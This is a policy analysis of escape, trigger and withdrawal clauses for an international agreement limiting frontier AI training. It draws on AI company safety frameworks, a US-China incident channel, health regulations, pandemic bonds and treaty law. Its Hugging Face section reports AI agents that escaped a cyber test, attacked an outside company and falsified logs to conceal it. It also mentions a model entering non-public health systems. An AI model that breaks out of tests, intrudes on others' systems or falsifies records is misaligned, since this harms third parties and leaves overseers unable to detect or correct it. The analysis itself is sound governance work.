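AI companies have written their own clauses about rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce required safeguards if another developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious AI risks.

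OpenAI argues that a dangerous system elsewhere raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk. The clause limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, because they must stay more protective than the rival's. However, if every developer had this clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

Anthropic's earlier policy had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026, the company went further with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

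The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps two conditional promises to delay. First, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. This delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Second, Anthropic will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, while its own highly capable models do not yet match those competitors' overall risk reduction. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

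The earlier versions of the policy always left Anthropic free to revise its commitments, and warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar ones. Some readers had nonetheless understood the policy as a commitment to pause even if nobody else did, and objected to losing it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports another justification for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a capability threshold, because reaching one could force expensive safeguards or a pause.

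The two companies' clauses have opposite effects when a company is unsure about a rival. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it confirms that the competitor's system exists. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, or strong evidence that its competitors are all containing the risk, so it can continue when it is unsure. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. A competitor's secrecy could therefore release Anthropic from both promises without any breakthrough, and Anthropic itself would decide whether either condition was met.

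OpenAI's burden of proof is the better model for a treaty, but Anthropic's worry is reasonable. If states could escape the limit only with proof of a rival's secret project, a careful state might obey it until it had lost its lead.

### How large a breakthrough has to be

Anthropic gives no figure for a "significant lead", but a treaty would need one. A trigger that applied whenever a rival took first place would be far too sensitive. In September 2026, OpenAI's Astra led in mathematics while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led narrowly in software engineering, so each company could have claimed that the other had overtaken it.

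The usual gap between rivals is a more useful starting point for defining a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues estimated a gap of about six months between the United States and the nearest Chinese company. That estimate is a year old and covers only two countries, but it suggests that a change worth a few weeks of progress should not count as a breakthrough.

How far ahead a technical advance puts a laboratory depends on how quickly everyone else is improving. The laboratory in the opening example cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to an eighth. If algorithmic efficiency normally grows threefold a year, that is an extraordinary breakthrough, equal to 23 months of progress. If efficiency grows sixteenfold a year, the cut equals nine months of progress, and if it grows sixtyfold, only about six months, which would be an ordinary lead.

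Measurement error can also be larger than the lead. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon runs from 75 to 350 minutes, a gap of about nine months of progress if time horizons double every four months. Testing two models on the same tasks would make the comparison more precise, but a rival with a secret model would not submit it for testing.

Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model offers a different measure, the speed of AI progress. A model can qualify if progress becomes twice as fast, probably because AI systems are doing much of the research. If a year normally brings a ninefold gain from compute and algorithms combined, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Version 3.0 used 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admitted that it had been hard to make measurable.

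Tracking a rival's speed gives the others some warning. A rival that starts six months behind and moves twice as fast as everyone else will draw level after six months and be six months ahead after a year. If the others notice the acceleration early, they can respond before they lose their lead. But they would need information from inside the rival's laboratories, since public releases may come months after the progress they reflect.

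A clause for a suspected breakthrough outside the agreement could combine these elements:

> If two members present independent evidence that an outsider has trained a model above the limit, the technical panel asks the outsider to answer within 30 days and to admit neutral inspectors. If the outsider refuses and the panel finds the evidence credible, then after a further 60 days any member may train up to the outsider's estimated level. This permission ends after six months unless the panel renews it, and it ends immediately if inspectors find that the report was false.

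Under this invented clause, neither a refusal nor a rumour is enough on its own. The panel would have to check that the two members' evidence was independent, because intelligence services share reports and both members may have relied on the same mistaken source.

The 90-day wait is the hardest number to set. Battleships took years to build, so the three-month wait in the 1936 treaty did the parties little harm. A rival developing AI at twice the normal speed would gain three months on the members during the wait, which is half of a six-month lead. The agreement could reduce this loss by letting members prepare data and chips in the meantime, as long as they did not begin the training run.

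## Incidents as triggers

An agreement's review, escape or renegotiation clause could be triggered by an incident, meaning a harmful or dangerous event that has already happened. A government can hide a model more easily than the damage the model does. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, shuts down a hospital's computers, the staff know within minutes. Nobody would have to test a model, estimate algorithmic efficiency or get inspectors into a rival's laboratory. Governments can agree that the shutdown happened even if they disagree about how fast AI is advancing.

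Such a trigger comes late. In the opening example, months could pass between the laboratory training its model and somebody using it against a power grid, and the trigger would not fire in that time. Drafters can include near misses, such as an agent that escapes from a test without causing damage, but these are easier to hide and to dispute.

The cause of an incident may also be unclear. The hospital can prove that its computers stopped, but it may not be able to prove that an AI system stopped them, or on whose orders. Attribution is especially hard with open models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, agents running on an American company's models carried out one of the year's best-known intrusions. Yet in November, *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models".

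A government that wants to leave an agreement can stage an incident. On 26 November 1939 the Soviet Union claimed that Finnish artillery had killed four of its soldiers at the border village of Mainila. Finland denied this and proposed a joint inquiry. Two days later the Soviet government renounced the two countries' non-aggression pact, and on 30 November it invaded. Historians generally think that Soviet forces fired the shells. Staging an AI incident could be easier, since a state could use a rival's public model to attack its own servers.

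Hiding an incident may be easier still. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 only two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. A computer intrusion may leave no evidence except the records on the machines involved.

### The channel between the United States and China

The two leading AI powers have started to build an incident procedure. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), Bessent said on 20 September 2026, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. President Xi visited Washington later that week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and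 an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet is almost identical but refers to "SI", or super intelligence. The Trump administration uses this term for AI in general, but a government that wanted to avoid reporting something could take it literally, since no system yet qualifies as superintelligence in the usual sense.

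Neither text defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. As published, the agreement provides a way to communicate but contains no trigger condition.

According to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), Bessent was still planning to propose notification a week after the summit, and he thought Beijing would agree to it. The talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological threats.

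Bessent was more definite on 10 November, when he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That would not cover an attack that a government detected but could not trace.

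Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency's account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named superintelligence as an area for cooperation, and the two agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention the incident channel. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

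Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", Frudd reports. Bessent described only one, the unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions. That understanding has a similar gap, because the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major military actions, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

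The Shenzhen meeting therefore confirmed that both leaders want to keep talking about AI risks, but they apparently did not settle what an incident is or who would report it. The military talks have produced more meetings. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communication on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), though their memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished. As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year.

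### Testing the definitions on Hugging Face

Analysts interviewed by VOA suggested what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

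These definitions give different answers for the intrusion into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into it during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers what the company learned and when:

- 11–13 July: the agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
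- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- 26 August: OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish detailed reports.

METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The table assumes that OpenAI would have told the US government on the day it identified its agents, and that the government would then have had to tell China.

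| Definition | Would it cover the intrusion? | When notice would be due |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an autonomous agent | Yes | From 20 July |
| Sisson: accident or unexpected behaviour during research | Yes | From 20 July |
| Bessent, November: serious incident involving a country's own models | Only if it was "serious" | From 20 July, or never |
| Bessent, September: could affect national security | Arguable | From 20 July, or after officials understood its scale |
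| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Never |

Even under the broadest definitions, notice would not have come until a week after the attack ended. But Beijing would still have learned that hundreds of agents could escape a test and attack a real company together.

Same-day reporting is an optimistic assumption. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 normally gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under a fifteen-day deadline, the US government might not have heard from OpenAI until 4 August.

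If the victim had been a Chinese company, the four days between 16 and 20 July could have been dangerous. China would have known about an intrusion by American software, while the United States might honestly have denied knowing about it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who warns that in such a case it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A duty on the government whose models are responsible does not help until somebody knows whose models they are. The victim's government should therefore be able to send an inquiry and get a quick answer, even if only that an investigation has begun.

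Investigators also need reliable records. The Hugging Face agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. So an AI system could hide an incident without any human deciding to hide it. Developers could keep copies of the logs where their agents cannot alter them.

A definition based on intrusion would miss events that might affect national security without a break-in. Brown reports one possible example: Bessent said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. A definition based on harm could miss a case in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

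### Four questions instead of a definition

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, had to solve a similar problem, because nobody can list every future disease. Their Annex 2 names four diseases that a state must always report, including smallpox and SARS. For other events that might concern other countries, including those of unknown cause, the state asks four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
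2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify WHO.

An AI agreement could adapt these questions to ask about harm to people or infrastructure instead of public health, and about agents or stolen models crossing borders instead of disease. The Hugging Face intrusion was unusual, and the agents had shown that they could reach outside systems over the internet. If the government had learned of the incident on 20 July, those two answers would have required notice by 23 July, without anyone having to decide whether the harm was serious. The Australian case would probably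 have qualified for the same reasons.

This procedure will produce many notices about events that turn out to be minor. That is tolerable under the regulations because notification alone does not create an emergency. WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is an emergency and, since the latest amendments, at which of two levels.

| Level | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | At least two of the four answers are yes, or a listed disease appears | The state where the event occurs |
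| Public health emergency of international concern | An extraordinary event puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response | WHO's Director-General, after advice from an emergency committee |
| Pandemic emergency | Such an emergency, caused by a communicable disease, also meets conditions on spread, health systems, disruption and the need for a response | WHO's Director-General, after advice from an emergency committee |

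The committee consists of outside experts, and its advice does not bind the Director-General. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway on 23 July.

WHO's members added the pandemic level in June 2024, and it took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected the amendments. The United States rejected them in July 2025. To reach this level, a disease must have spread widely to and within several states, overwhelmed their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid international action involving governments and societies as a whole.

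### Declarations that came late

Having a procedure does not guarantee a quick decision. Guinea's Ebola outbreak became public on 23 March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had said in June that the epidemic was out of control. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's response in 2015 criticised the delay and suggested an intermediate level of alert, which would have given officials an option between declaring a full emergency and doing nothing.

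WHO was faster with COVID-19, but still met criticism. It learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. China replied on 3 January, although the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. Tedros declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again.

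The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for declaring an emergency by 22 January 2020. But it found a much longer delay after the declaration, because many governments waited through February to see what would happen. Declaring the emergency eight days earlier might have helped less than making governments respond to the declaration.

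Reporting promptly can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within two days several countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. Another government that found a new variant could reasonably decide to wait for more evidence before reporting it.

### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried to avoid slow decisions about pandemic aid by setting numerical conditions in advance. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, which paid investors high interest in return for the risk of losing their money. If an outbreak met the conditions, the money would go to poor countries to fight it. The scheme also included $105 million of similar insurance contracts.

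For a coronavirus, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country, continued growth in the number of cases, and a waiting period of at least twelve weeks from the start of the outbreak. China passed 250 deaths at the beginning of February 2020, and Iran passed 20 before the end of that month, but because of the waiting period the bonds could not pay before late March. The growth condition delayed payment further, and an independent firm did not confirm until 17 April that the outbreak had met all the conditions.

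The scheme then released about $196 million for 64 countries, eleven weeks after WHO declared an emergency. By then, the disease had killed about 150,000 people worldwide.

The pandemic bonds paid nothing during the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Ebola killed more than 2,200 people, but the scheme also required 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda had only a few. Jonas (2019), a former World Bank economist, criticised this design in *Pandemic bonds: designed to fail in Ebola*. The bonds were meant to help contain outbreaks early, but a well-contained outbreak would never have met the conditions.

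The numbers prevented some disputes, since no government had to persuade investors that the outbreak was serious. Payment was delayed because every condition had to be met, so the slowest one determined the date. An AI clause that required deaths in two countries, a completed investigation and proof that an AI system was responsible would have the same defect. It would rarely give a false alarm, but it might not be met until nobody doubted the danger.

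### What an AI agreement can borrow

An AI agreement could copy the low threshold for notice, the higher threshold for an emergency, and the rule that states must report an event even if they don't know its cause. WHO may also use reports from unofficial sources and ask the state concerned to verify them. A similar power would suit AI incidents that a researcher or a victim discovers first.

The time limits would have to be shorter than the 72 hours that the health rules allow for assessment and notice, because the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted that long. While agents are still active, a government should send a first message as soon as it has credible evidence, and send corrections later.

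An AI incident would be harder to confirm independently than a disease outbreak. Once a disease crosses a border, doctors in another country can take samples and identify it themselves. Much of the evidence of an AI incident is on the developer's servers, and the developer may face lawsuits or lose customers if it discloses too much. The United States and China also have no equivalent of WHO to examine that evidence, and either would probably object to an investigator the other had chosen.

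Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to reporting AI incidents than to reporting disease outbreaks. A government gains no military advantage from an outbreak, whereas a report of an AI incident may reveal a new capability or an unprotected system. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The first notice could therefore contain only what the other government needs to protect itself, such as which systems are at risk, whether the agents are still active and how to recognise them.

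South Africa's experience suggests that notice of an incident should also, by itself, open only an inquiry or a review. If reporting an incident immediately allowed the other parties to suspend the compute limit, a government would have a strong reason to hide it. Deliberately concealing an incident should have heavier consequences than reporting one, but only after an investigation that both sides accept. Requiring such an investigation would also make a staged incident less useful, because a government could no longer free itself of its obligations simply by accusing its rival, as the Soviet Union did after Mainila.

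## Open-ended clauses on extraordinary events and changed circumstances

Drafters who cannot list every test score or incident that matters can add a general standard, such as "extraordinary events" or "unforeseen developments". Negotiators can agree on such a standard much faster than on a number and how to measure it, which may take months. However, their governments may then argue for years about what the standard covers, whereas anyone with the data can tell whether a numerical trigger has been met.

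In the opening example, a trigger tied to the number of chips in each country would not have covered the laboratory's new training method. An "extraordinary events" standard would have covered it, along with almost anything else a government chose to call extraordinary. Three standards from older treaties show how arguments over such broad wording tend to go.

### Extraordinary events and supreme interests

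Many arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject matter, have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording is deliberately vague. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005), written by two of the NPT's negotiators, traces it to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. A 1962 British and American draft had listed specific reasons for leaving, including a violation by another party and a dangerous nuclear test by a state outside the treaty. It would also have let a party call a conference to assess the situation.

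The outsider they had in mind was China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wanted no wording that hinted at China's future actions, so the negotiators replaced the list with "extraordinary events" and dropped the conference. Drafters of an AI agreement could face the same difficulty, because a trigger that described an outsider's AI programme precisely enough to be useful would also reveal which country the parties distrusted.

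The United States and the Soviet Union put the clause into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Either country could leave by giving six months' notice and stating the extraordinary events behind its decision. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. The American note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the end of the Soviet Union, the spread of weapons of mass destruction to other states and groups, and the development of long-range missiles by several states.

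None of these events was sudden. The Soviet Union had dissolved ten years earlier, and the note described weapons spreading since 1972. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the administration gave notice after failing to win Russia's approval for weapons tests that the treaty prohibited. The administration therefore used the clause more to leave the treaty after a failed renegotiation than to respond to a surprise.

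Russia did little to resist the U.S. withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. President Vladimir Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia (Boese, *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*). The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 with little protest (Boese 2002, *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*). Bunn and Timerbaev think a new treaty on nuclear warheads was probably part of what Russia got in return.

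The ABM Treaty had a separate provision for new technology. According to an official summary of the treaty, the two governments agreed to discuss how to limit any defences "based on other physical principles" that either side invented. An AI agreement could likewise provide for consultations on unfamiliar training methods, so that a government worried about one would have an option short of withdrawing.

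North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT met much more opposition. The NPT requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice, with its reasons, to the other parties and to the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to see undeclared sites. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' alleged bias. North Korea suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect.

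On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect immediately. It claimed that 89 days of notice had already passed in 1993, leaving only one. In KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), the government blamed American hostility, including Bush's placing of North Korea in an "axis of evil" and an alleged plan for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. It also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons", but it tested one in October 2006.

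Other governments and officials disputed the withdrawal. The Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10* collects the first reactions. IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei pointed out that a withdrawal takes three months, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan urged North Korea to reconsider, and the United States condemned the decision. In February the IAEA's Board declared North Korea in further breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which did not act because China and Russia wanted negotiations. NPT members never issued a joint statement on whether the withdrawal was valid, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011).

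Bunn and Timerbaev argue that North Korea's reasons did not meet the standard. The military exercises it cited were hardly extraordinary, since they had taken place many times before, and they had nothing to do with the spread of nuclear weapons. This reading of the text is persuasive, but it did not keep North Korea in the treaty. The duty to give reasons helped other governments criticise the withdrawal, and the three months' notice was meant to give the Security Council time to respond.

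In an AI agreement, the phrase "related to the subject matter" would exclude even fewer events than it does in a nuclear treaty. AI affects trade, employment and defence, so a government could plausibly connect a recession or new export controls on chips to the agreement. Drafters could narrow the clause by requiring that the events affect the danger from AI systems or the parties' ability to control that danger.

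### Fundamental change of circumstances

A state may be able to leave a treaty even without a withdrawal clause if circumstances have changed fundamentally. Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires that the parties did not foresee the change, that the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

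The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances as an established rule of customary international law, usable only in exceptional circumstances. Customary law also binds states that have not joined the Vienna Convention, such as the United States. According to the American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, American officials considered relying on this doctrine before Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, but one later indicated that the United States might use the treaty's own withdrawal clause instead. That route was easier because the clause appeared to leave the decision to each party.

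Two judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) show how demanding Article 62 is. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1973), Britain challenged Iceland's plan to extend its exclusive fishing zone from 12 to 50 nautical miles. The two countries had agreed in 1961 that either could take a dispute over such an extension to the Court. Iceland refused to take part in the case and argued that changes in fishing and in the law of the sea had ended the agreement.

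The Court held that a change must make performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". Better fishing methods might endanger Iceland's fish stocks, but they had not transformed its obligation to let the Court settle the dispute. This was exactly the sort of dispute the two countries had expected in 1961.

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) concerned a system of dams on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and announced in 1992 that it was ending the treaty, citing the fall of communism, the project's declining economic value, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The Court rejected all of these grounds. It found that the political changes were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose, and that lower profits had not radically transformed the obligations.

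The Court also found that the environmental developments were not "completely unforeseen". Hungary could have used the treaty's provisions that allowed both countries to take new knowledge into account.

By that reasoning, the more carefully the parties to an AI agreement provide for surprises, the harder it becomes for any of them to rely on Article 62 later. The MIRI draft, for example, allows its technical body to change compute thresholds as methods improve. If a government wanted to leave because of an efficiency gain, the other parties would probably reply that they had all expected such gains and provided a remedy.

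On the Court's past reasoning, a claim under Article 62 would probably fail if it were based on a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, thinks in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that the article would probably apply. The members' shared lead could certainly have been an essential basis of their consent. But anyone drafting an AI agreement now would be likely to discuss outsiders, as Scher and colleagues do, so the parties could hardly say that they had not foreseen the problem. The obligation to train below a fixed limit would also remain the same, although it would have become much more dangerous to obey.

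### Unforeseen developments

Trade law uses a similar phrase, "unforeseen developments", for a milder remedy. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947, lets a country restrict imports of a product if rising imports cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers. The rise must result from both unforeseen developments and the country's trade obligations, and the restrictions may last only as long as necessary to prevent or repair the injury. This is an escape rather than a withdrawal because the country remains in the agreement.

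The first important dispute was about tariffs on women's fur felt hats, which the United States had lowered in 1947. Fashion then moved towards hats with a velvety finish, which took more labour to make and foreign producers could supply more cheaply. The United States withdrew the lower tariffs in December 1950, and Czechoslovakia complained.

In 1951, a GATT working party defined unforeseen developments as those that a country's negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee. Most members agreed that a change in hat fashions did not qualify, since fashions always change. However, they accepted that American negotiators could not have foreseen how strongly this change would affect competition. The working party also gave the United States the benefit of reasonable doubt and ruled against Czechoslovakia.

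This made the condition easy to meet, and the phrase later fell largely out of use. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect in 1995, did not repeat it. But in two cases in December 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Article XIX still applied and that a country had to demonstrate unforeseen developments as a matter of fact. One of these rulings, *Korea – Dairy*, distinguished "unforeseen", meaning unexpected, from "unforeseeable", meaning impossible to predict. In *US – Lamb* (2001), the Appellate Body added that the country had to demonstrate the unforeseen developments before it applied the restriction.

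The United States failed this stricter test in *US – Steel Safeguards* (2003). It had imposed tariffs of up to 30% on many steel products in March 2002. Its trade commission blamed unexpected events, including the Asian and Russian financial crises and the continued strength of the dollar. The WTO panel thought these events could plausibly have increased steel imports, but found that the commission had not shown how they increased imports of each product covered by the tariffs. The Appellate Body agreed in November 2003, and the United States lifted the tariffs the next month.

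Governments won a dispute over the same two words in 1951 and lost one in 2003, so the parties to an AI agreement with this wording would be unsure what they had to prove. If they adopted the steel test, a government that wanted to suspend the compute limit after an efficiency gain would first have to show that the gain, and not a stolen model or weak inspections, had made the limit ineffective. This would rule out many convenient excuses, but a government might need months to gather the evidence.

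The steel tariffs also lasted more than twenty months before the United States removed them. A wrongful suspension of a compute limit could do lasting harm in far less time.

### When someone predicted the surprise

Forecasters publish so many predictions about AI that somebody will have predicted almost any jump. The eightfold efficiency gain in the opening example surprised the parties, but it falls well within MIRI's forecast range of a 2- to 200-fold gain in a year. A government that opposed suspension could cite that forecast as proof that the gain was foreseen.

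The strength of this argument depends on whose foresight counts. Article 62 concerns what the parties themselves foresaw, so an outsider's blog post would not be enough, though a briefing to the negotiators might be. The working party in the hats case asked what the negotiators could and should have foreseen, which makes published forecasts more relevant. Even then, a forecast with a very wide range does not show that anyone expected the upper end. If it did, fashion magazines from 1947 would have been enough to defeat the American claim in the hats case.

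The hats case offers the most useful distinction for AI. Any competent negotiator knows that efficiency will improve, so improvement alone should not count as unforeseen, though its size and speed might. Epoch AI's warning that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades would be good evidence that a complete solution after fourteen months was unexpected. But a government could probably find another expert who had expected it sooner.

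The table applies the three standards to three invented events. The first column of answers assumes that the state invoking the clause decides for itself.

| Event | "Extraordinary events" | Article 62 | "Unforeseen developments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed falls to an eighth in a year instead of a third | Met if the state says so | Probably not met, since the parties expected efficiency gains | Arguable, because of the size of the gain |
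| An outsider trains a better model than any member has | Met if the state says so | Probably not met if the drafters discussed outsiders | Arguable, if the outsider was far behind at signing |
| The limit costs a member more economic growth than it expected | Doubtful, but hard for others to stop | Not met, judging by the Danube case | Doubtful, since any limit has costs |

Drafters can avoid much of the argument by recording what they expect. For instance, the agreement could contain this invented sentence:

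> The parties expect that no model trained below the limit will complete half of the agreed cyberattack tasks within three years of signature. If one does, they shall treat this as an unforeseen development, whether or not anyone predicted it.

The parties would no longer need to search old forecasts or private briefings to establish what they had expected. But the sentence covers only one kind of event, so they might still want a general standard for other events.

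### A numeric safeguard for farm products

The WTO's Agreement on Agriculture has a special safeguard that requires neither unforeseen developments nor proof of harm. A country can use it only on products for which it converted non-tariff barriers into tariffs and reserved the right to use the safeguard. The country may charge an additional duty when imports rise above a set volume or the price of a shipment falls below a set level, but it cannot use both triggers for the same product at the same time.

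The volume trigger starts from average imports over the preceding three years. The base level is 125% of that average if imports supplied up to 10% of domestic consumption, 110% if they supplied between 10% and 30%, and 105% if they supplied more. The country then adds the latest yearly change in consumption, but the final level may not fall below 105% of average imports.

Suppose a country consumes 100,000 tonnes of a product a year and has imported an average of 8,000 tonnes. The base level is 10,000 tonnes. If consumption rose by 500 tonnes in the latest year, the country can impose an additional duty once imports exceed 10,500 tonnes. That duty can last only until the end of the year and may be at most a third of the ordinary one, so a 30% tariff could rise to 40%.

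The price trigger is normally based on the average price from 1986 to 1988. If that average was $100 and a shipment arrives at $70, the importing country may add a duty of $6. The first 10% of the fall adds no duty, and the part between 10% and 40% adds a duty of 30% of that part. At $50 the additional duty would be $14, because a higher rate applies to the part of the fall beyond 40%.

These rules let a customs office decide within days what took the WTO more than a year to decide in the steel case. They also allow false alarms, since a country can raise the duty even if its farmers are doing well, but this is acceptable because the additional duty is limited. The same reasoning would support a numeric AI trigger that tightened the limit slightly and temporarily, but not one that released a party from it.

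The percentages would not transfer to AI. Imports that grow by 10% a year stay about 21% above the average of the preceding three years, so they never reach a trigger set at 125% of that average. A quantity that triples every year is always about six times its average over the preceding three years, so it would meet the trigger every year. For AI, drafters would do better to set the trigger on a change in the growth rate and to avoid the price trigger's fixed reference period. A baseline from the 1980s is a poor guide to prices today, and an AI baseline could become outdated within a year or two.

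### Finke's survey and ratings

Finke asks how an agreement to limit AI should end or loosen. The paper surveys eight treaties or treaty regimes: the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successors, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the ozone agreements. None sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave.

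Finke then assesses possible conditions for raising the compute limit against four criteria. An accurate condition would be met only when states had dealt with the risks, even if companies tried to manipulate it. A verifiable one would leave no doubt about whether it had been met. The other two criteria are whether the condition preserves the parties' sovereignty and whether it has worked in earlier agreements.

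| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| The agreement expires on a set date | Low | Medium | High | High |
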